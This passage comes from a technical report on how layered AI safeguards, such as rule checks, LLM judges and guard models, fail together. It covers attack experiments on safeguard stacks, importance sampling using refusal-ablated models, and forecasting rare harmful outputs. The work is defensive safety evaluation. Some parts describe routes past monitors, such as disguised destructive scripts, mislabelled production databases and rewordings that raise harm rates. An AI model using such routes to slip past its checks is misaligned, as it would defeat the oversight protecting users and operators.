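Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), so together they were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. For the rule layer and the judge, n is ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119), so they were equivalent to about 2.1.

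The pattern held when Yang counted referrals as misses. Pairs of judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and all four judges together were worth 1.65. A rule layer with one judge was worth more, between 1.9 and 2.1.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. A pair made up of a DeepSeek judge and GPT-5.5 was worth 1.26 layers when referrals counted as misses, which is within the range for pairs of Claude models. This weakens the case for Eslamimehr's recommendation to reduce shared causes by mixing vendors.

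It also fits two 2025 papers that Yang cites. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when models from different companies are both wrong, they agree in most cases. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models sharing more errors are worse at overseeing one another. A developer who uses one language model to check another should therefore expect them to share some mistakes, even if different companies made them.

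### Independent layers that catch little

A layer can score high for independence and still miss many harmful actions. On cloud infrastructure, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (53%). Its miss rate of about 6% on the other two collections makes it look better than it is, because its developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after finding gaps with the other. Even if the rule layer and the judge are perfectly independent, a 53% miss rate means that the rules let through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

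The count of equivalent layers, n, is also hard to interpret when miss rates are unequal. If the worse layer misses every action that the better one misses, it adds nothing, yet n is still above 1. On the cloud collection, this minimum value of n was between 1.54 and 1.73 for the four pairs of rule layer and judge. The measured values were not much higher, between 1.75 and 2.05, and 87 actions are too few to distinguish them clearly from the minimum.

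Improving one layer can also leave the stack no better. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. The new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, because all four judges had already caught every cloud action that the rules caught.

By contrast, the original rule layer caught many actions that the judges had missed. The four judges can form four different stacks of three. Across those stacks, adding the rule layer caught 86 missed actions in total, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. A developer would not have predicted this from miss rates alone, because the rule layer was no more accurate than a typical judge.

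Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another team's test set, RedCode-Exec, and every layer missed most of them. The rule layer's misses and the judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Much of the overlap seemed to arise because some cases were hard for every layer, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. The near-zero correlation on the first 560 actions therefore depended partly on which actions were tested.

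### Why the experiment did not establish independence

A correlation too small to detect may still be large enough to matter. Yang therefore planned an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The experimenter chooses what range of values counts as close enough to independence, and must then show that the true value lies inside it.

Yang used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses a case the rule layer missed, divided by the odds that it misses a case the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means the layers miss independently. Yang chose a range of 0.5 to 2 for the test. If two layers each miss 1 demand in 1,000, an odds ratio of 2 means about 2 joint failures per million demands, compared with 1 under independence. Passing this test would therefore be useful evidence if the ratio stayed the same at such low miss rates.

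None of the four pairs of rule layer and judge passed. The 90% intervals for their odds ratios were 0.31 to 10.02, 0.56 to 2.32, 0.37 to 1.79 and 0.36 to 1.35. Three of the pairs had too little data to pass even if the odds ratio was exactly 1. With referrals counted as misses, one pair passed before Yang corrected for testing four pairs, but not after.

A looser criterion, a correlation φ below 0.30, also could not establish independence. All four pairs met it, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, and Yang had written in advance that a criterion met by such a pair could not be used to certify independence. The 0.30 limit would also be far too loose for rare failures, because a correlation of 0.30 between two layers that each miss 1 demand in 1,000 means about 300 joint failures per million demands.

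Yang wrote the plan after analysing an earlier set of verdicts, so it was not completely blind, but it fixed the criteria before the new verdicts arrived. Yang rightly concludes that the experiment detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but did not establish independence.

The stack also didn't stay fixed during the test. Yang had asked for one version of Claude Opus, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had replied. Yang later repeated the test with fixed versions. The individual miss rates changed a good deal. An older version of Claude Sonnet missed 21 of the 560 actions, while the newer one had missed 95. But the misses of the pairs of judges still overlapped heavily, and the rule layer still showed little correlation with any of the judges.

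### A seven-layer stack under attack

Yang's actions came from fixed collections, but in August 2026 Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failures when an attacker was searching for them. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. They chose a weakly protected model because correlations between failures are impossible to measure if there are hardly any failures.

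They argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- whether the same harmful requests succeed against each safeguard when the attacker can write a new prompt for each one;
- whether two safeguards both miss the same prompt, which is the joint failure in the formula for correlated layers;
- how often an attacker gets through the assembled stack, with all its layers running in order.

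None of these can replace the others, because different prompts may get past different layers, and when layers run in sequence, earlier ones can change the input to later ones.

For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed needed to know how much agreement to expect without any safeguards, so they ran the attack three times against the unprotected model and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. With no safeguards to share a weakness, this figure reflects how much the requests differ in difficulty and how consistently the attack and the grader behave.

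One safeguard, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers, blocked nearly everything. The 15 pairs that did not include it had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Only five of these exceeded the control value of 0.62, none by more than 0.026, although correlations this high would normally suggest strong shared weaknesses. The three control correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Adjusting for how often each request had succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

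The safeguards still failed on the same requests, so this negative result does not show that they were independent. Shared failures are a problem for a deployer whether the requests or the safeguards cause them. The experiment did not find any extra overlap caused by a particular pairing of safeguards. Without the control, Alotaibi and Ahmed could easily have blamed the safeguards' designs for a pattern that appeared with no safeguards present.

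The second quantity also needed a control. When every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, two of them blocked no prompts and changed no answers. Their correlation was exactly 1, which could be mistaken for a perfect shared weakness. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Four of the seven layers therefore did almost nothing against these prompts, and their correlations mostly reflected this inactivity.

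The guard model again provided most of the protection in the assembled stack. Attackers succeeded on 2.3% of attempts against all seven layers together and 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to be sure of. Without the guard model, the other six layers together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Counting only the requests that had beaten each of the six layers on its own would have predicted 47%.

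The prediction was also too optimistic for all four pairs of layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled and attacked. Randomness in the attack probably explains much of the error. Suppose two layers do nothing, so the attack succeeds on 74% of requests, as it did against the unprotected model. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two separate attacks would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, so combining the separate results would make two useless layers appear to help. For three of the four pairs, the predicted success rate was 65% to 67%, while attacks on the assembled pairs succeeded 72% to 76% of the time.

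The layers also interacted on harmless prompts. When each layer was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer. The combined layers refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Some layers change how the model answers, so a list of what each one blocks isn't enough to predict their combined effect.

### How many demands it takes to measure dependence

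Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses harmful requests more readily. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, too few for a reliable comparison, because a handful of requests changing from one run to the next was enough to change the result. The three control correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, no pair of safeguards seemed to exceed the control, but the data no longer supported that conclusion after the third.

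Safeguards that miss 1 demand in 1,000 would make this far worse. The next table assumes two equally reliable, independent layers. It gives roughly how many demands a tester needs for an 80% chance of showing that they are independent, with the usual 5% risk of error. The middle column is for measuring joint failure directly and showing that it is less than twice as common as independence predicts. The last column is for passing Yang's test, which requires showing that the odds ratio lies between 0.5 and 2.

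| Each layer's miss rate | Demands to measure joint failure | Demands to pass the odds-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 18 million |

The first row shows why 560 actions were not enough. Each tenfold improvement in the layers means both tests need about a hundred times more demands, because both depend on shared misses. The tester has to run enough demands to expect ten or twenty shared misses, and two independent layers that each miss 1 demand in 1,000 produce only one per million. The numbers in the last row exceed the 3 million failure-free demands needed to claim a rate of 1 in a million, but a stack with exactly that rate would rarely get through 3 million demands without a failure.

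Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use simple algebra to explain why testing for independence doesn't reduce the testing needed. For two layers with miss probabilities p₁ and p₂, independence means that P(both miss) equals p₁p₂, and a tester can't check that without measuring P(both miss), which is the measurement they hoped to avoid. They can avoid it only with other evidence that limits the dependence, which may be available if one layer is simple enough to verify by analysis.

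Running the gates in order saves some work. If the rule check misses 1 demand in 1,000, only about 3,000 of 3 million demands reach the judge, which is the slow and expensive part. If the judge catches all of them, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the demands that get past the rules. However, the tester still needs 3 million realistic demands to find those 3,000, and this is the same experiment as testing the whole stack.

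It would be much quicker to write 3,000 harmful actions that the rules don't catch, but the judge's miss rate would then depend on why the rules missed them. No judge missed more than three of the 46 cloud actions that got past Yang's rule layer, counting referrals as catches. Nobody had written a rule for most of those actions, and the judges could plainly see what they did. If the rules had missed them because each one ran a destructive script with a harmless name, a judge given only the command might have missed nearly all of them.

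## Importance sampling for failures too rare to observe directly

A tester can write thousands of harmful actions that get past a rule check, but nobody knows how often real demands resemble them. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing trials from a proposal, an altered distribution in which joint failures are common, and tracking how much likelier the proposal made each failure. The tester then divides each failure's weight by that factor. The method has long been used in finance and manufacturing, and since 2024 several groups have adapted it to language models.

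### The estimator

Let x stand for one complete trial, including the demand, the model's output and every layer's verdict. Under real conditions the trial has probability p(x). Let F(x) be 1 if the trial ends in joint failure and 0 if it does not. The joint failure probability P is the total probability of the failing trials:

P = Σ p(x)F(x)

Ordinary testing draws trials from p and counts the failures. Now suppose the tester draws from a proposal instead, under which the same trial has probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

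P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

This is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)]F(x) over trials drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw N trials from q and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the trial's weight. If the proposal makes a failure 1,000 times more likely, that failure counts as 1/1,000 of a failure.

Suppose P is 1 in a million and the proposal makes every failing trial 100,000 times more likely, so that 1 trial in 10 fails. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001. In 1,000 trials the tester sees about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or 1 in a million. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would take about 111 million trials to reach the same precision.

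The estimator is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failing trial that can really happen. This means that its estimates average out to P over many repetitions, though any single run can still be badly wrong.

The tester has to be able to calculate the weights, but any part of the trial that the proposal does not change cancels out of the ratio. If the tester alters only the agent's model, the weight depends only on the probability of the agent's output under the original and altered models. The judge can run as usual, and the tester does not need to know the probability of its verdict.

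A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight is therefore a product of ratios, one per token. If the original model gives each token 1.1 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight is about 117 after 50 tokens and about 190 million after 200.

### What makes a good proposal

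Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the estimator's variance into two parts. (This is a different Yang from the author of the experiment on an agent's gates.) In simpler notation, their formula is

Var(P̂) = (P²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's trials that fail, and D is the variance of the failing trials' weights divided by the square of their average. The first part shrinks as failures become more common under the proposal. The second part is zero if all failures have the same weight, and grows if the proposal makes some failures far more common while hardly affecting others.

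The ideal proposal would draw only failing trials, in the proportions in which they really occur:

q(x) = p(x)F(x)/P

Every weight would then equal P, and a single trial would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because it contains the unknown P, but a usable one should likewise aim to make every kind of failure more common by the same factor.

Testers often measure how uneven the weights are with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For 100 failures with equal weights, it is 100. If 99 failures have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, it is about 3.9, because one failure accounts for about half of the estimate. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value is a much weaker reason to trust it, because the calculation includes only the failures the tests found.

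### Joint failure as the event

For a stack with two gates, a trial fails if the action is harmful and both gates miss it:

F(x) = H(x) × M₁(x) × M₂(x)

H(x) is 1 if the grader labels the action harmful, and each M(x) is 1 if that gate lets the action through. The estimator does not change, because it works for any yes-or-no event. The tester has to run the grader and the real versions of both gates on every trial.

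If the trials start from prompts, P̂ is a rate per prompt. Dividing it by the chance that a prompt leads to a harmful action gives the rate per demand. If the model's refusals count as one of the layers, every harmful request is a demand, so no division is needed.

To save testing, the proposal must also favour harmful actions that the gates are likely to miss. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful on 1 prompt in 1,000, and 1 harmful action in a million gets past both gates. A harmful action then gets past both on 1 prompt in a billion. If the tester alters the agent so that all its actions are harmful, the gates still miss only 1 in a million, and measuring that rate takes as many demands as with the unaltered agent. It could take more, because an agent altered to do harm may do it more blatantly.

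Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal on a signal that is easier to measure than the event itself. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A signal that misses some of the failures is a serious problem, but one that also favours harmless outputs matters little, because these count as zero in the estimate. For the two gates, a developer with access to the judge's internals could use the probability that the judge allows the action. The rule check is harder to use because it shows only whether an action contains a forbidden pattern, not how close it came.

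### A proposal that misses the main route

Suppose joint failure can happen in two ways. On 9 demands in 10 million, a configuration file labels the production database as a test database, so a destructive command looks like routine cleanup. On 1 demand in 10 million, the agent runs a destructive script under a harmless name. The joint failure probability is the sum, 1 in a million.

The tester knows about disguised scripts but has not thought of mislabelled databases. The proposal therefore raises the probability of the script failure to 0.1 and leaves the database failure at 9 in 10 million. Each script failure has a weight of 0.0000001/0.1, or 1 in a million. A run of 1,000 trials typically contains about 100 script failures and no database failures, so the estimate is 1 in 10 million. The next table compares this proposal with one that raises the probability of both failures evenly.

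| Proposal | Failures in 1,000 trials | Typical estimate | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both routes 100,000-fold | about 100 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| Raises only the script route | about 100 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |

The second estimate is ten times too low, but nothing in the results shows the error. The weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum.

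The estimator is still unbiased. About one run in 1,100 includes a database failure. The proposal did not make this failure more likely, so it has a weight of 1 and adds 1/1,000 to the estimate, which is then a thousand times too high. Averaged over all runs, these rare overestimates exactly offset the usual underestimate. The true standard error is about 30 in a million, which is thirty times the quantity the tester wants to measure and about three thousand times the apparent error.

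The tester would need about 3.3 million demands to have a 95% chance of finding the database failure by ordinary sampling, slightly more than the 3 million needed to test the stack directly.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in very small language models with one, two or four neural network layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities using only 65,536 runs of the model.

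Two of the methods used importance sampling that altered the inputs. The first changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tended to favour the target. The second took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and could pick up effects that depend on combinations of tokens. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

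Both importance sampling methods beat an approach called activation extrapolation, which models the network's internal activity and calculates how often that model would produce the rare output. In the better version, Wu and Hilton split the activity into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. They combined every sample of one part with every sample of the other, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method needs fewer real samples because it assumes independence, as a developer does when multiplying the miss rates of two layers. In both cases, the estimate can be wrong if the assumption is false.

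These comparisons make all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A tester facing an unknown failure rate would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

They also point out that importance sampling over inputs is at least as hard as finding an input that fails. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. If a stack's failures were similarly hidden, samples from the proposal might never include one, and the estimate would be zero.

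### Harmful answers to a fixed request

A model can also give a harmful answer by chance to a request it usually refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they took one answer from each model by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 more answers.

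| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures depend on the grader, a small model trained to flag harmful answers. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests.

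To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction in which the two differed most consistently, and partly removed it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and have the original finish it. In the second case, the ratios for the tokens the original writes are exactly 1. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests and used one proposal for all of them.

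The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating harm rates of about 1 in 10,000 took 500 samples. The method also worked for measuring flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most when the bad answers were rarest.

The evidence extends only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the 10,000 ordinary samples used as a reference contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference is itself very imprecise. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample from the comparison, which removed about 73% of the requests for Phi-4. They also report much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, that nobody has checked against ordinary sampling.

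Their most important finding for a safety case is that rewording a request can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the refusals. Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about 1 in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst rewrite, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28% on its own worst rewrite. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates often produced harmful answers.

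If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, Phi-4's average harm rate would be at least 0.19/26, or about 7 in 1,000. That is nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt therefore gives little information about the rate on real demands, because a missed wording, like a missed route, can account for almost all of the risk.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

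Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, choosing ones whose true probabilities they could calculate. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most of their 319 events, a given token appears somewhere in a short output. Every ordinary output helps to measure such an event, even if the token never appears, because the model gives the token some probability at each step and the tester can add these probabilities up. This gave precise reference values for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

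Their method trains a copy of the model to be the proposal:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy to raise the probability of the target token, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the weights have become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
4. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy and draw fresh outputs for the estimate.

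For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, importance sampling needed about 1,100 GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens each to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even when Yang and colleagues counted the work of training the proposal distribution, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient for these events, at each output length they tried.

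With only 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. An estimate of 1 in a million with that accuracy would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 15 million to 15 in a million. Such an estimate could distinguish a stack that meets the target from one a thousand times worse, but not from one ten times worse.

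Joint failure requires several conditions at once, so the closest comparison is with the events that required three tokens to appear in any order. These were much harder to estimate than single tokens. The rarest had a probability of about 4 in a million and took 4,096 outputs to estimate within a factor of ten. Single tokens took about 350 at the same output length, although they were at least 37 times rarer. Including training, the method was only 11 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on the rarest three-token event, and about 146 times less efficient on the most common one. Part of the reason is that ordinary sampling needs fewer outputs when events are less rare. But the proposal distribution also had to cover every order in which the tokens could appear, and joint failures could vary far more than that.

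Estimation was also harder on the larger model, Gemma-2, which needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 for single tokens of similar rarity. The training signal was almost ideal in these tests, because the tester knew exactly which token to make more likely. When Yang and colleagues trained a proposal on one token and used it for events that also involved other tokens, the error grew. A tester looking for unknown weaknesses in a stack of safeguards would have a much vaguer signal, and no true value against which to measure the resulting error.

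### Markov chains instead of a trained proposal

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) adapted a technique from statistical physics that does not need a separate proposal model. The tester takes one output, cuts it off at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. A rule based on a numerical score determines whether the new version replaces the old one. Repeating this many times gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output depends only on the one before. The rule favours high scores, so the chain drifts towards unusual outputs. The tester runs the chain with several strengths of this preference for high scores, then combines the results and reweights them to recover the original probabilities.

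They tried this on a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, the chain reached scores whose probabilities were orders of magnitude too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Some of the least readable stories it found repeated a syllable dozens of times, a failure that few testers would have thought to look for, and the model assigned these stories quite high probabilities.

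A chain uses only the model's outputs, so outside testers can run it without seeing the model's weights. It also needs a score that rises gradually as the output gets closer to failure. Harm is often all or nothing, so the tester has to find a gradual score to use in its place. For a stack, the tester could combine a grader's harm score with the scores of the classifiers meant to block the output.

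A chain can also miss failures without warning. Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their token events, with somewhat more computing time than their own method, which uses trained proposals. For a token that appears in about 6 outputs in 10,000, both methods' estimates were close to the truth. For one that appears in 1.1 outputs in 100,000, both were about a third too low. The other three tokens had probabilities between 1.8 in a million and 1.4 in 100 million. The chain never produced any of them in 128,000 outputs and gave an estimate of zero for each, while the trained proposals came within 40% of the true values. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, however, and did not tune the chain to each event. Dorman and colleagues were cautious about their own estimates for the rarest events. Doubling the length of their chains changed some of these estimates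 by nearly their full value, though they thought the order of magnitude was probably right.

### Why lower bounds are easier to prove

Nazeri and colleagues calculate lower bounds on the harm rate without sampling error. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that answer. Their program uses the model's internal activity to guide its search for harmful answers in the tree, then adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Any harmful answers it misses would only add to this total, so the true harm rate is at least that high, although a poor search makes the bound weaker.

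Proving an upper bound this way is much harder. To prove that harm is rarer than 1 in a million, the program would have to find harmless answers that make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability, which is usually spread over an enormous number of answers. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs that are only ten tokens long. So Nazeri and colleagues calculate their upper bounds from ordinary samples, using the Clopper–Pearson interval.

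The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be huge. For a version of Llama 3.2 asked about robbing a bank, one setting gave a lower bound of about 9 in 10 million and an upper bound of 12%. Each bound used only about 1,000 generated tokens, which for the upper bound meant about 29 sampled answers. More sampling would reduce the upper bound, but only slowly.

Importance sampling has the same asymmetry. The estimator is never negative and its average is P, so it can reach 20 times P in at most 5% of runs, because otherwise its average would exceed P. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that P is at least a twentieth of the estimate, however bad the proposal is. In the example with two routes, the usual estimate of 1 in 10 million supports a claim that joint failure happens on at least 1 demand in 200 million. A developer who wants to show that failures are rare needs an upper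 limit, and the estimate provides no comparable one without an argument that the proposal covers every important route.

These methods are therefore better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. If a search finds harmful outputs that get past every layer and whose probabilities add up to 5 in a million for some prompt, then a claim that the stack fails at most 1 time in a million on that prompt is false. To be used on a stack, the search would have to count only finished answers. Nazeri and colleagues stop following a branch as soon as the text becomes harmful, since nothing written afterwards can undo the harm, but an output classifier might still block the answer after the next sentence.

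### Obstacles to testing a whole stack

None of these five studies estimated how often a whole stack of safeguards fails. Angell and colleagues came closest, using real harmful answers, but they tested models alone, with a grader as the only other component.

Access is probably the easiest obstacle for a developer to overcome. Steering a model or training an altered copy requires its weights, and calculating the importance weights requires its token probabilities. The developer of the agent's model has both, but an outside assessor or a company that builds agents on somebody else's model usually does not. Access to the gates is less of a problem because the tester needs only their verdicts.

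Fixed inputs are a more serious limitation. Both Angell et al. and Yang et al. estimate a probability for one prompt at a time, whereas a claim about joint failure covers the whole operational profile. The tester would have to sample prompts from real use, estimate a rate for each and average them. Since a change of wording can raise the rate by a factor of more than 100,000, a few prompts missing from the sample could account for most of the true average. A proposal distribution could alter the prompts as well as the outputs, as Wu and Hilton did with random strings, but then the tester would need to know how probable each prompt is in real use.

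A grader's false alarms can dominate the estimate. If the grader mistakes an ordinary, harmless answer for a harmful one, that answer's weight may be close to 1, because the proposal has hardly changed its probability. One such mistake in 1,000 trials adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times a true rate of 1 in a million. Having a person review the failures with the largest weights catches these false alarms but not the harmful answers that the grader missed.

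Long agent runs are the hardest case. Yang and colleagues used outputs of at most 50 tokens and Angell and colleagues used single answers, while a coding agent may write many thousands of tokens and read the results of its commands along the way. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns with a simulated user, but they have not tested it. The simulated user's replies cancel out of the weight if the simulator is the same for both models, though the estimate is only as realistic as the simulator. The agent's own tokens do not cancel, and small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over thousands of tokens. A tester could alter the model for only a few tokens and then switch back to the original. With 20 altered tokens and differences of up to 10% each, the weights would stay below 7. But this helps only with failures that depend on those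 tokens, and the tester would have to know where in a long session to place them.

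## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

An importance-sampling estimate counts only the failures seen in the test, each weighted by its likelihood ratio. A tester who extrapolates instead measures how the failure rate changes under conditions where failures are common, fits a line to the trend, and extends the line to conditions where nobody has seen a failure. This estimate can cover failures that never appeared in the test, but only if the trend continues.

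### The worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst of many queries will be, given a much smaller test. A query that a model nearly always refuses still has some probability p of drawing a harmful answer. A tester can often measure p without ever seeing that answer, because the model assigns a probability to every token. Jones and colleagues turn p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that 1 query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

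ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then solve for Q at a larger n.

The method could apply to a stack of safeguards if the tester can work out, for each demand, the probability p that every layer misses it. Suppose a test of 1,000 demands gives the first two rows of this table. From the first row to the second, demands become ten times rarer and −ln p halves. The fitted line continues this pattern, halving −ln p each time demands become another ten times rarer.

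| Demands at least this risky | −ln p | p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% | extrapolated |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% | extrapolated |

The joint failure probability is the average of p over all demands, or about 9 in a million if the line holds. The tester gets this estimate from a test of 1,000 demands, which would produce no joint failures 99 times out of 100. However, about 98% of the estimate comes from demands rarer than 1 in 1,000, the part of the line that nobody has measured.

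Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used two Claude models and the base models behind them, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases.

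Although 72% of the forecasts were wrong by less than one order of magnitude, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The errors were far smaller when Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted the useful ones. But that method can hardly detect probabilities much below 1 in 100, so there was less room for large errors.

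The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their reworded requests. Harm rates estimated on 30% of the 7,725 requests reliably predicted how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. This was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first.

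### A kind of query missing from the test

Even with an unchanged distribution, a small test may contain none of the queries that matter most. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculate how likely this is. If a kind of query makes up a share ε of the distribution, the chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among N later ones is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

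Suppose 1 demand in 100,000 involves a destructive script with a harmless name. There is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 demands contains none of these while a million real demands contain at least one. The ten highest scores in the test then all come from other kinds of demand. Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting the line to more scores or replacing it with a more flexible curve does not help, because the test holds no information about the missing kind of demand.

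They also found errors on real prompts. They took toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

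Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. But the training requires examples of the rare kind of failure, and they did not test it on unanticipated kinds.

### Undoing the fine-tuning that made a failure rare

A developer usually has an earlier version of a model, or can make a less safe one, in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy altered to stop refusing. As they moved from the altered copy towards the original, the logarithm of the rate at which the model complied with a harmful request fell in a roughly straight line. They measured the rate at several points where it was high and extended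 the line to estimate the rate for the original. This method matched ordinary sampling at identifying which requests the original would sometimes comply with, and used up to 30 times fewer runs. They warn that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

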